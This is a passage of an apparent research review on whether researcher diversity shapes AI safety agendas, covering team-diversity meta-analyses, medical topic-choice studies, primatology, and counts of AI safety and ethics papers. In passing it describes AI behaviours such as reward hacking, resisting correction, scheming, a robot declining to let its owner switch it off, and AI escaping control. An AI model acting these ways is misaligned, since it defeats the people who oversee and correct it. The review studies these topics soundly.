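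Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) models how communication affects scientists who must choose between two treatments without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks more promising and shares the results with colleagues. When everybody shares with everybody, an unlucky run of early results can persuade the whole community to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but are more often right. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues (2017) later found that this advantage appears only when the problem is fairly hard. In Zollman's model, all the scientists know from the start that both treatments exist.

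Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, similarly found in simulations that a group could do better if its members followed a randomly chosen solution that improved on their own than if they always followed the best solution they knew of.

These models partly support the critics. If most AI safety researchers attend the same conferences and apply to the same funders, they might abandon a promising line of work too early. But the models also offer an alternative to the critics' explanation, because a community can crowd onto one approach even when its members are demographically mixed and each responds sensibly to the evidence. Paying people to work on the less popular approach might spread researchers across approaches without changing who they are.

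The models also leave out the possibility that nobody in the field has thought of a problem. Kitcher's chemists know both methods, and Zollman's scientists know both treatments. Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists can leave part of the landscape unexplored, but the modellers have already defined the whole landscape. If a field overlooks surveillance because none of its members have lived under it, as standpoint theorists would predict, that problem isn't one of the options in the model. A modeller could represent this by letting scientists with different backgrounds see different options, but would then be assuming the link between background and agenda that critics want to prove.

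### What happens in real teams

Experiments and surveys can test whether diversity helps real people, who misunderstand and distrust each other in ways that simulated solvers don't. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues put 699 people in groups of two to five and gave them tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. This general ability correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and somewhat more strongly with their average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking did worse.

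Groups with a larger share of women also did better, with a correlation of 0.23, apparently because the women scored higher on the test of reading emotions. This isn't evidence that gender diversity helps, because the share of women is highest in all-female groups, which have no gender diversity. The finding may not be robust. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for an effect of the number of women or of turn-taking.

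The evidence on diversity itself is much larger. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports, after searching in 13 languages. They registered their plan in advance and decided to treat any correlation below 0.1 as insubstantial. All three kinds of diversity that they studied fell below that threshold:

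| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Effect sizes | Average correlation with performance (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 1,105 | 0.014 (0.001 to 0.026) |
| Cognitive | Level of education, subject of degree | 747 | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) |
| Job-related | Time in post, function | 786 | 0.042 (0.025 to 0.058) |

A correlation of 0.014 means that demographic diversity accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in team performance. Job-related diversity accounts for only about 0.2%. The average correlation for demographic diversity may also be slightly too high, because significant negative results seemed to be missing from the published literature.

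The correlations behind these averages vary widely between studies. Wallrich and colleagues estimated that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diversity may noticeably help some teams and harm others. They cite one study that linked ethnic diversity to better performance in American federal agencies, and another that linked it to worse performance.

The figures on research teams are the most relevant to AI safety. Diversity had an average correlation of 0.058 with performance in research and development teams, compared with 0.020 in other teams, and the difference came mainly from job-related diversity. Cognitive and job-related diversity, but not demographic diversity, also correlated more strongly with performance when the work required creativity. Differences in nationality, degree subject and function had small positive correlations with performance,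 while differences in race or ethnicity had no significant correlation. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that the first three reflect distinct bodies of knowledge. If so, a team of computer scientists might gain more from a lawyer or a colleague trained in another country than from one who differs from them only in ethnicity. But gender diversity also had a small positive correlation, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

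What Wallrich and colleagues call cognitive diversity consists mostly of differences in qualifications, which is a much cruder concept than the one in Hong and Page's model. Two physicists with the same degrees count as identical even if they would approach a problem in completely different ways. The measure also treats a physicist and an economist as different when both would build the same equation. A weak correlation between diversity of qualifications and performance therefore doesn't rule out a stronger effect of differences in thinking. Most of the evidence is also correlational, so performance may explain diversity instead of the other way round. For example, a successful company may find it easier to recruit a diverse team.

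Friction within teams may be one reason for the small averages. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams and found that more demographically diverse teams had more social categorisation, in which members divide each other into "us" and "them". Hong and Page had already noted that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust, though they thought it plausible that race, gender and age influence how people approach problems. Their simulation leaves out conflict and mistrust, and its solvers pass solutions to each other without misunderstanding.

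### Disagreement in AI development

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply this research to the people who build and test AI systems. They worry that developers discard disagreement too readily. When annotators label messages as hateful or harmless, for instance, developers often keep only the majority's label. If seven out of ten annotators miss a slur that the other three recognise from experience, the majority vote loses the information the developers needed.

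Fazelpour and Fleisher treat social identity, including discipline as well as demographic traits, as a proxy for perspective. They describe two ways that diversity can help a group. In the first, which resembles Hong and Page's model, people with different backgrounds may bring different knowledge and methods, so their errors are less likely to coincide. They expect this to matter most for tasks that are complex, uncertain or dependent on knowledge of a particular setting, and to matter little for routine work. Trying to make an AI model misbehave before its release is probably a task where it would matter. A former fraudster might get past safeguards that five programmers could not, because he would try different tricks.

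This argument is weakest where it infers people's perspectives from their identities. A laboratory could add more to its range of ideas by hiring ten men trained in law, epidemiology, accounting and military planning than by hiring equal numbers of men and women from the same computer science department who had all read the same books about AI risk. Results for research teams suggest that discipline is a better proxy than gender or ethnicity, but its average effect is small too. Where possible, it would be better to look for differences in thinking directly, for example by asking candidates to list ways a new model could cause harm and seeing whose lists overlap least.

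The second way doesn't depend on this link. People in a socially mixed group expect to disagree, so they prepare more carefully and share more of what they know, and they feel less pressure to conform. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite experiments in which people in homogeneous groups assumed that their colleagues already shared their views and failed to pass on important information. A mixed group could therefore reason better even if its members began with the same ideas. But this benefit requires a workplace where junior staff can contradict senior ones, and the small average correlations suggest that many teams get little of it.

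Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that disagreement takes time and causes friction. They suggest controlling who hears from whom, similar to Zollman's less connected communities, and asking people for their reasons as well as their verdicts. For example, if two testers disagree about whether a model is safe to release, recording that one of them tested it in Hindi would be more useful than recording how they voted.

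These suggestions could improve AI safety research without changing which risks it covers. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that people also disagree about how to formulate a problem, but the tasks they discuss most, such as labelling data and testing models, begin after somebody has chosen the question. The meta-analyses have the same limitation. They mostly measure how well teams performed, and a team can perform well on a problem that wasn't worth its time. Suppose a laboratory adds a fraud investigator to a team that tests AI models for deception. She may devise much better tests, and the laboratory may then spend even more on deception because the work is going well. She may think police surveillance is the more urgent problem, but her opinion will affect the agenda only if she has some say over what the team does next.

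## Evidence from other sciences

Experiments on teams mostly measure how well people solve a problem they have been given. To find out whether newcomers choose different problems, economists and sociologists have studied fields whose membership varies, mostly by gender or race. They know most about medicine, where neglecting a question can injure people. Women break down the sleeping pill Ambien more slowly than men, so women who took the standard dose could still be sluggish when driving the next morning. American authorities eventually halved the recommended dose for women, as Fossum (2017) recounts in *Women on the research team ensure more nuanced medical research*.

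### Who studies what

In *One and a half million medical papers reveal a link*, Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues (2017) tested whether women are more likely than men to look for sex or gender differences. They estimated the gender of each paper's authors from first names and countries, and used a separate database to find the papers that had analysed their results by sex or gender. They found 3,394, about 2 in every 1,000.

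Figures from Nielsen and colleagues imply that about 1.7 per 1,000 papers with a male first author included a sex or gender analysis, compared with 3.2 per 1,000 with a female first author. Part of this gap arises because the share of authors who are women varies by country, specialty and the disease studied. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found that the odds of a sex or gender analysis were 1.66 times as high when the first author was a woman, and 1.56 times as high when the last author, who usually has the final say over a medical project, was a woman. The odds for an all-female team were about three times those for an all-male team.

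These figures don't show whether women brought the interest in sex differences or joined researchers who already had it. The team accepted that women may choose areas where researchers already consider sex and gender important (Medical Xpress, 2017). Adjusting for disease removes only some of this problem, because a woman who wants to study sex differences in heart disease can look for a heart laboratory that already does. The database may also have missed papers. Nielsen and colleagues read 500 of the papers it listed and judged 488 correctly classified, but that check couldn't detect papers missing from the database.

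Race is also associated with choice of topic. Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, examined 157,549 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Scientists propose their own projects for these grants, so the applications show what they want to study, before the NIH has chosen which projects to fund. They used software to sort the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Eight topics, which featured words such as "socioeconomic", "disparity" and "adolescent", accounted for 37.5% of applications from Black scientists. Eight others, on subjects such as cartilage and the cornea, had no Black applicants.

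NIH funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from White scientists, and Hoppe and colleagues attributed over 20% of that gap to topic. A later reanalysis found that reviewers had scored the topics Black scientists preferred, such as research about communities, much like other topics. NIH funded fewer of these projects mainly because it sent them to institutes that could fund a smaller share of their applications.

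The main weakness of the comparison is that Black and White applicants also differed in where they worked. About 34% of Black applicants were at institutions in the bottom fifth for NIH funding, compared with 22% of White applicants. Scientists of any race whose universities can't afford equipment such as electron microscopes may choose research that doesn't need it, such as interviewing patients.

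*Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) found similar sorting in a much broader set of subjects. It covered 5.4 million articles from 2008 to 2019 and 1.6 million first authors based in the United States. Within the social sciences and humanities, Black authors were especially common in work on racial discrimination and African American culture, Latino authors in work on immigrants and political identity, and women in work on families and gender-based violence. In health research, Black authors often wrote about sexually transmitted diseases; the women focused more on African Americans and the men more on gay men.

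Kozlowski and colleagues had to infer race from surnames. If the census shows that 70% of people with a certain surname are Black and 30% are White, an author with that name counts as 0.7 of a Black author and 0.3 of a White one. This probably understates the real differences between groups. The larger limitation is that data on who writes about which topics don't explain why they write about them. A Latino economist may study immigration because it interests him, or because his department hired him to teach it.

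Inventors show the same pattern. *Who do we invent for?* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2021) analysed the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. IESE, the business school where Samila works, puts the total at more than 430,000. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference persisted over decades and across research areas, so it doesn't seem to come only from women working in gynaecology.

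Koning and colleagues concluded that thousands of inventions for women are missing partly because there are too few female inventors. That estimate also assumes that the women who didn't become inventors would have chosen problems much as existing female inventors did. Koning wrote in The Conversation that women received only 12.8% of American patents by inventor in 2020. The women who do persist in such a male-dominated profession may be unusual, since a woman with endometriosis, for example, may have had a stronger reason than most to do so.

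### When men's universities admitted women

A third factor could explain all these correlations. The women's movement, for example, might have brought more women into universities and also persuaded the men there to write about gender. *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* (Truffa and Wong, 2025) addresses this problem by studying 76 all-male American universities that began admitting women between 1960 and 1990.

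Truffa and Wong's method relies on universities having become coeducational at different times. If one university admits women in 1969 and a similar one waits until 1976, both experience the same women's movement and the same academic fashions between 1968 and 1974. Suppose that by 1974 the first publishes six more papers a year on gender than it did in 1968, and the second publishes four more. Four is then an estimate of the increase that would have happened at the first university anyway, and the other two are the estimated effect of coeducation. Truffa and Wong combined many such comparisons in a single statistical model.

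Historians say men's universities began admitting women because applications were falling. The best male students no longer wanted to go to these universities, and administrators hoped coeducation would bring them back. Yale's president told alumni in 1967 that he was less concerned with what Yale could do for women than with "what can women do for Yale". The comparison would be misleading if universities had instead admitted women because their professors were already turning to questions about gender.

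Truffa and Wong also tested the assumption in their 2024 working paper. Research on gender had not been growing significantly faster at these universities just before they switched. The date a university switched was unrelated to the share of women among its researchers and to trends in how often student newspapers mentioned women's rights.

Women's share of the graduating class rose from 7% to about 28% within three to six years. Over the same period, the universities published 44% more papers on gender than the model predicts they would have without the change. The average university had been publishing about four such papers a year, so the increase was roughly two more a year. Most of the increase came from research that included female subjects or compared the sexes.

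Truffa and Wong attribute only 6% of this increase to changes in the faculty's gender balance. Researchers who were there before the switch, most of them men, published 57% more papers on gender after it, up from about 0.05 to 0.08 per person per year. For example, Roy Schafer, a psychologist at Yale, had new female students who challenged Freud's views on women. Four years after Yale became coeducational, he published "Problems in Freud's Psychology of Women".

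Students also influenced research by taking part as subjects. Psychologists often experiment on undergraduates, and at an all-male university their subjects were mostly men. The increase in psychology papers on gender was concentrated in experimental work. Truffa and Wong couldn't tell whether the women had given psychologists new ideas or had only made female volunteers easier to recruit.

When Truffa and Wong measured papers on gender as a share of each university's output, rather than counting them, the effect was not statistically significant, but their data were too noisy to detect an effect of the size they expected on that measure. Coeducation also brought new courses and more female assistant professors, so they measured the combined effect of these changes and the arrival of female students. The published version has the same 44% estimate, and the data and code are public, so other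 economists can check how much the estimate depends on Truffa and Wong's choices.

Truffa and Wong estimate that the growing share of women among undergraduates explains about 19% of the growth in gender research at American universities between 1960 and 2015. Even if that estimate is right, the makeup of the student body was only one of several influences. Other economists have found that grant money and the deaths of leading scientists can also redirect research.

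Work on entrepreneurs supports the idea that the people around someone can change what that person works on. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025), in *Social push and the direction of innovation*, compared innovators with their customers in the United States and Finland. Innovators tended to create products for people of their own gender, age and social class, even within narrow product categories. This could simply be because people do business in markets they know. A rich founder may understand sailing equipment better than discount groceries, and investors may trust him more in that market.

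The three economists therefore looked for people who hadn't chosen their companions. They used the nearly random assignment of young men to dormitories during military service, according to a seminar abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022). Entrepreneurs who had lived with men from poorer families were more likely to create products classed as necessities. In *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality*, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025) report a similar effect from variation in the incomes of college peers in Finland, but no effect on what the entrepreneurs earned. These results are better evidence of cause than the match between innovators and customers. But starting a company differs from choosing a research problem, since an entrepreneur soon learns whether anybody wants the product.

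### How primatology changed its questions

Feminist scholars often cite primatology, the study of monkeys, apes and their relatives, as an example of newcomers to a field asking different questions. Counts of papers and patents reveal little about how this happens. In the 1950s and 1960s, influential accounts of savanna baboons described troops held together by their dominant males and paid little attention to females except as mothers and mates. Many women then entered the field. By the 1980s, primatologists were describing females who competed for rank, formed alliances and pursued their own sexual strategies.

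The American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy studied langur monkeys at Mount Abu in India in the 1970s. Males who took over a troop sometimes killed its infants. Other researchers had attributed the killings to stress from overcrowding, but Hrdy argued that the males benefited, because a mother who lost her infant was soon ready to mate again. She then asked what females could do about it, and suggested that a female who mated with several males would leave each of them unsure whether he was the father, and so less likely to attack her next infant. Earlier observers had seen females mate with several males, but few had asked what the females gained from it.

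Research methods also changed. An observer who writes down whatever catches his eye will record many fights between males and little quiet feeding. In 1974 Jeanne Altmann, a baboon researcher who had first studied mathematics, recommended watching each animal for a fixed length of time in a prearranged order. A researcher would then gather as much data on a low-ranking female as on the dominant male, even if he found the male more interesting.

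Primatology might have changed in much the same way without the women. In 1972 the biologist Robert Trivers, a man, argued that the sex that invests more in its offspring should be choosier about mates, which gave any evolutionary biologist a reason to study females. Field projects were also getting longer. Observers who followed the same monkeys for years could see that in many species the females stay in one troop for life while the males come and go, so a troop's lasting relationships are mostly between females.

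Hrdy used the new evolutionary theory herself, which makes it hard to separate its influence from hers. In a 1997 essay, the primatologist Linda Fedigan thought her field had adopted much of what feminist critics of science were asking for, though many of her colleagues would have rejected the label "feminist science". Wylie's archaeologists of gender were similarly reluctant to call themselves feminists. In both fields, women seem to have helped change the questions without first agreeing on a political programme, but it is hard to tell how much they mattered in primatology without an all-male version of the field in the 1970s for comparison.

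### New ideas that other people ignore

Hrdy's colleagues argued about her ideas for years, but new ideas can also be ignored. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra and colleagues (2020) studied the doctoral theses of around 1.2 million US PhD recipients. They counted a thesis as novel when it connected two concepts that no earlier thesis had connected. Students from groups under-represented in their discipline made more of these new connections, but other scholars were less likely to take them up. Kozlowski and colleagues cite this finding as one reason to worry that unequal representation holds back innovation.

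Other scholars may have been right to ignore some of these new connections. But if the neglect is even partly unfair, counting who works in a field will overstate how much newcomers can change it. For example, a laboratory might hire someone who had studied police informers, and she might propose an original way to test whether AI models would betray their users to the state, but the laboratory might then give the computing budget to a more familiar project.

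### Which AI risks are similar

The effects in these studies are clearest for topics where researchers share something with the people they study or serve, such as a kind of body, an illness or a market. Some AI harms also fall on groups that researchers may belong to. Women are the main targets of fake sexual images, and a woman on a safety team may have a friend who has been targeted. A Yoruba speaker will notice that a model gives worse medical advice in Yoruba, while a colleague who speaks only English has no reason to test it. For such harms, the evidence from medicine is a reasonable guide, and a field with few women or Yoruba speakers will probably study them too little.

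State surveillance is a partial match, because people who have lived under it may know its effects but not its cause. Concentration of power is harder to classify. People who have watched an elected leader take over the courts may recognise the early steps sooner than people who haven't. But a small group with unchecked control would threaten nearly everyone else, including prosperous engineers in San Francisco, so no single gender or nationality has the particular stake in this risk that women have in endometriosis research.

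Misalignment is the AI risk least like these cases. If an AI system escaped human control, the harm could reach people of every gender, race and class, and no group has already suffered it and learned from that experience what to study. The studies also contain little evidence about technical subjects. Truffa and Wong left mathematics, physics and computer science out of their main analysis because researchers there rarely write about gender, and Kozlowski and colleagues mapped detailed topics only in health, the social sciences, the humanities and professional fields. Demographic background may still affect which technical problems people choose, but medical patents are poor evidence that it does.

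Even a large change in who works on AI safety might leave a neglected topic with a small share of projects, unless the newcomers also changed what their colleagues worked on. Suppose that 4% of projects by AI safety researchers who have never lived under heavy surveillance are about surveillance, and that researchers who have lived under it are 35% more likely to choose the subject, the same gap Koning and colleagues found between all-female and all-male teams. Raising the second group from 5% to 30% of the field would then increase surveillance's share of all projects from about 4.1% to 4.4%. If the second group were three times as likely to choose it, which is closer to the gap between all-female and all-male teams in Nielsen's data, the share would rise from 4.4% to 6.4%.

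When universities became coeducational, the arrival of women apparently changed what the men already working there studied. These men produced much of the extra research on gender, which supports Harding's view that members of a dominant group can learn to ask new questions. The nearest equivalent in AI safety may be the research fellows in its training programmes. If fellows came from more varied backgrounds, their supervisors might become interested in different risks. But these programmes probably favour applicants who already care about the problems their supervisors study, whereas Yale did not select its first female undergraduates for their views on research topics.

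## What published AI safety papers cover

Counting papers can show whether AI safety has gaps like those in medical research, though deciding which papers to count takes some care. The largest count is *Whose Safety?*, which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute. They analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences focus on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on AI ethics.

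A language model sorted the papers in two stages, reading only titles and abstracts. It first classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It then reread the 8,374 safety and ethics papers with longer instructions, dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side note, and recorded the topic, methods and harms of the remaining 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

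Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Across all ten conferences, safety therefore overtook ethics without displacing it, but at the seven general conferences ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025.

### How much work is about catastrophe

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, makes up 35%. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, makes up 19%, and alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, makes up 18%. Only 28 papers (1.3%) are mainly about the dangers that critics usually associate with the field. Fourteen of these cover scheming and deception, eleven test for dangerous capabilities, two cover ways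 to control a model that may be working against its users, and one covers biological risks.

In the same six years, these conferences published 883 papers on whether AI systems allocate things fairly, more than thirty times as many as on all four catastrophic topics together. This makes it hard to believe the simplest version of the critics' argument about these conferences, which is that a preoccupation with catastrophe crowds out work on everything else.

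However, 1.3% probably understates how much of the research is relevant to catastrophe. Each paper counts toward only one main topic, so a paper on finding signs of deception inside a model may count as interpretability. Adding the 113 papers on how people can supervise very capable systems and the 37 on the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents would raise the total to 178, or 8%.

Counting conference papers also misses much of the field's work. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, journals, workshops and company reports, as well as the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one might expect to find tests of dangerous capabilities. For example, they cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, but their count excludes it in the preprint form they cite. The count also excludes posts on the field's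 online forums.

The topics also changed quickly. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 about 60% were about attacking, testing or constraining them. The share on mathematical theory of agents fell from 18% to less than 1%. The 2020 percentages come from only 34 papers. Silva and Oduro plausibly connect the change to the spread of chatbots, which may have redirected the field regardless of researchers' backgrounds. It is hard to be sure, because the number of papers grew 38-fold, so the field must also have gained many new authors.

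An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, found a similar lack of work on catastrophe. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They sorted the 383 papers they kept into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, such as image classifiers failing on blurred photographs. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as AI systems resisting correction or rewriting their own code. This type also includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

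Noise may have come first partly because the search terms included "robust", which researchers often use for systems that cope with noisy data. The review also covers the field before most of its growth. About 85% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared in 2024 or 2025.

### Whose harm the papers mention

Silva and Oduro counted papers to test an argument from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter. In a 2003 essay, Wynter wrote that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white, middle-class man, as if he represented all human beings. Colonisers could then speak for humanity while treating Black and Indigenous people as less than human. Silva and Oduro think AI safety inherits this habit. If "humanity" tacitly means Wynter's "Man", researchers will call a harm catastrophic when it would affect him and bias when it affects only other people.

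They derived three predictions and said what results would contradict each one:

1. Research on racial harm will not spread to the conferences where safety researchers publish.
2. Safety researchers will rely on measurements of models rather than evidence from people and institutions.
3. Papers will describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem, even when a safety technique causes it.

Silva and Oduro report that all three predictions held. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. About 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, and about 1% studied people. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named a Black community.

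The most worrying examples are papers about safety techniques that themselves cause harm. In several, researchers found that toxic-language filters or alignment training disadvantaged speakers of African American English. They described this as an ethics problem. A safety researcher who never reads the ethics literature could keep using a technique without learning that it harms some users.

The 11.3% figure needs more caution because the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore be coded as not mentioning harm to people. Race is rare in the safety class partly because the sorting rule puts most work on social bias in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro therefore also examined where the papers on race appeared and what vocabulary they used, neither of which depends on how the papers were sorted. Only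 3 of the 254 papers on race described racial harm in safety terms.

Ethics researchers rarely name Black communities either, doing so in 77 abstracts (1.8%). At that rate, safety researchers would have done so in about 40 abstracts, so the fields do differ, but both numbers are small. Abstracts may also leave out topics the papers discuss.

The results support Wynter's argument less than they seem to, because a division of labour between disciplines would produce much the same pattern. A computer scientist who studies the inside of a model will use automated metrics whatever she thinks about humanity, and a sociologist who interviews tenants about a housing algorithm will probably send the paper to an ethics conference. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed and not on how severe the harm is, but they didn't measure severity. They also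 repeat other critics' claim that AI safety descends from eugenics, which a count of abstracts couldn't test.

### Two separate literatures

Safety researchers can reasonably leave some harms to AI ethics if ethics researchers study them, as many do with discrimination. But only 27 of the 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about surveillance and policing, although 949 were about privacy. Silva and Oduro's lists of 19 safety topics and 20 ethics topics have no separate category for the concentration of power. A problem that each community leaves to the other could get very little research from either.

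Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 216 keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442. They labelled papers and authors as safety or ethics based on keywords such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group. If researchers ignored the division when choosing co-authors, the figure would be about half, because the groups are similar in size.

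Yet 51% of these authors had keywords from both lists. The separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to give 83.1% if the calculation uses only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group. If the mixed authors were excluded, the headline figure omits the half of the authors who already work in both fields.

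Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the camps as fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 1% of authors appeared in 58.0% of these chains. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore comes from a few prolific authors who connect people within each camp as well as between them. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics.

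*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. Words connected with injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and words connected with catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. Both groups of papers discussed how to explain a model's decisions, how benchmarks mislead, and how a system could learn human values. Some of the difference in vocabulary may come from where the papers appeared, because the ethics papers all came from two conferences while the safety papers included preprints from laboratories.

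Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of papers as "disengagement". Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Only 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers rejected the other field's framing outright.

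Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. A paper about noisy sensor data, for example, gets a low score because racial injustice has nothing to do with its subject. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model's scores was only moderate on engagement (0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and weaker on combining the fields (0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

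### How the definition changes the result

The four studies count different things as safety:

| Study | Safety papers | Ethics papers | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 | 4,226 | Work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 | 2,959 | A broader set that also includes robustness and explanation in narrower systems |
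| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 | None collected | Work on safe, robust or aligned AI with a stated safety motive |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 1,780 | 1,775 | An extension of the 2025 collection with papers from 35 laboratories and other researchers |

Ethics papers outnumber safety papers by almost two to one in the first study, but the two are nearly equal in the second. The studies cover somewhat different conferences and also define ethics and safety differently. To measure the effect of the definitions, Silva and Oduro compared how the two studies classified the 4,317 papers that were in both collections. They put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in their ethics class, but only 27% of the safety papers in their safety class. Most of the other safety papers went into reliability or general machine learning. For example, Roytburg and Miller count a paper about the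 blurred photographs as safety research, while Silva and Oduro count it as reliability research.

Governance is another source of disagreement. Roytburg and Miller list "AI governance" and "AI regulation" among their ethics keywords, so a paper on regulating AI to prevent extinction could count partly or wholly as ethics, even if its author works for an AI safety organisation.

A broader definition of safety also makes research on catastrophe look like a smaller part of the field, because it includes papers on topics such as noisy data.

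Once the definition is fixed, these counts are good evidence of what a particular set of publications covers, but much weaker evidence of why. None of the four studies recorded the gender, ethnicity or nationality of the researchers whose papers they counted, so none can show whether women or researchers from India choose to study different AI risks. Nielsen and colleagues could compare what men and women chose to study in medicine because they had estimated each author's gender. Somebody could do the same with Silva and Oduro's data, which they have promised to release. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that some of the tension between safety and ethics may arise because the two fields draw on different disciplines, but they leave that question, and the influence of funding, to other researchers.

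The counts also don't measure how much attention a problem deserves. Someone who expects AI to entrench racial injustice may think eight safety papers mentioning race are far too few, unless the ethics literature covers the problem well enough. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control may also find the 28 papers on catastrophic dangers far too few.

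## How computer science, mathematics and philosophy framed the problems

The research agendas that guided AI safety are better evidence than paper counts of how researchers came to see something as a problem. Paper counts show only what researchers publish. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists wrote most of the early agendas, and each group brought its own idea of what a problem looks like.

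### What each discipline contributed

Philosophers contributed the idea of a single agent with a goal. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both thought humanity had to work out how to control such a system in advance.

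Philosophers also supplied the argument from expected value, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and a research programme would cut that to 0.09%. The programme would save 800,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. But if it cut the risk by only a thousandth as much, the figure would be 800, and nobody can measure the probabilities well enough to tell which figure is right. The argument also doesn't favour misalignment over concentration of power, because a dictatorship that lasted forever would be an enormous loss too. The picture of the single agent does direct attention to misalignment, because it includes an AI system with a goal but no governments, companies or courts.

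Mathematicians contributed models of ideal reasoners and proofs about how they behave. In one kind of model, a robot doesn't know whether its plan would help or harm its owner, and it can either act at once or let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 20% chance of costing her 10. Acting at once is worth 6 points on average. If she always judges correctly, letting her decide is worth 8, so a robot that wants to help her will let her decide. But if she misjudges 30% of plans, good and bad alike, letting her decide is worth only 5, and the robot does better by acting at once. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) notes that formal work in AI safety often assumes perfectly rational agents. The proof is valid, but psychologists would need to study whether it applies to real people.

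Computer science contributed the objective function (the score that training tries to maximise), the benchmark (a shared test on which researchers compare their systems) and the habit of studying the model by itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought these together.

### The five concrete problems

Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wanted to turn worries about advanced AI into work that other computer scientists could start on immediately. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

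1. Avoiding negative side effects: the robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. Avoiding reward hacking: if the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.
3. Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
4. Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
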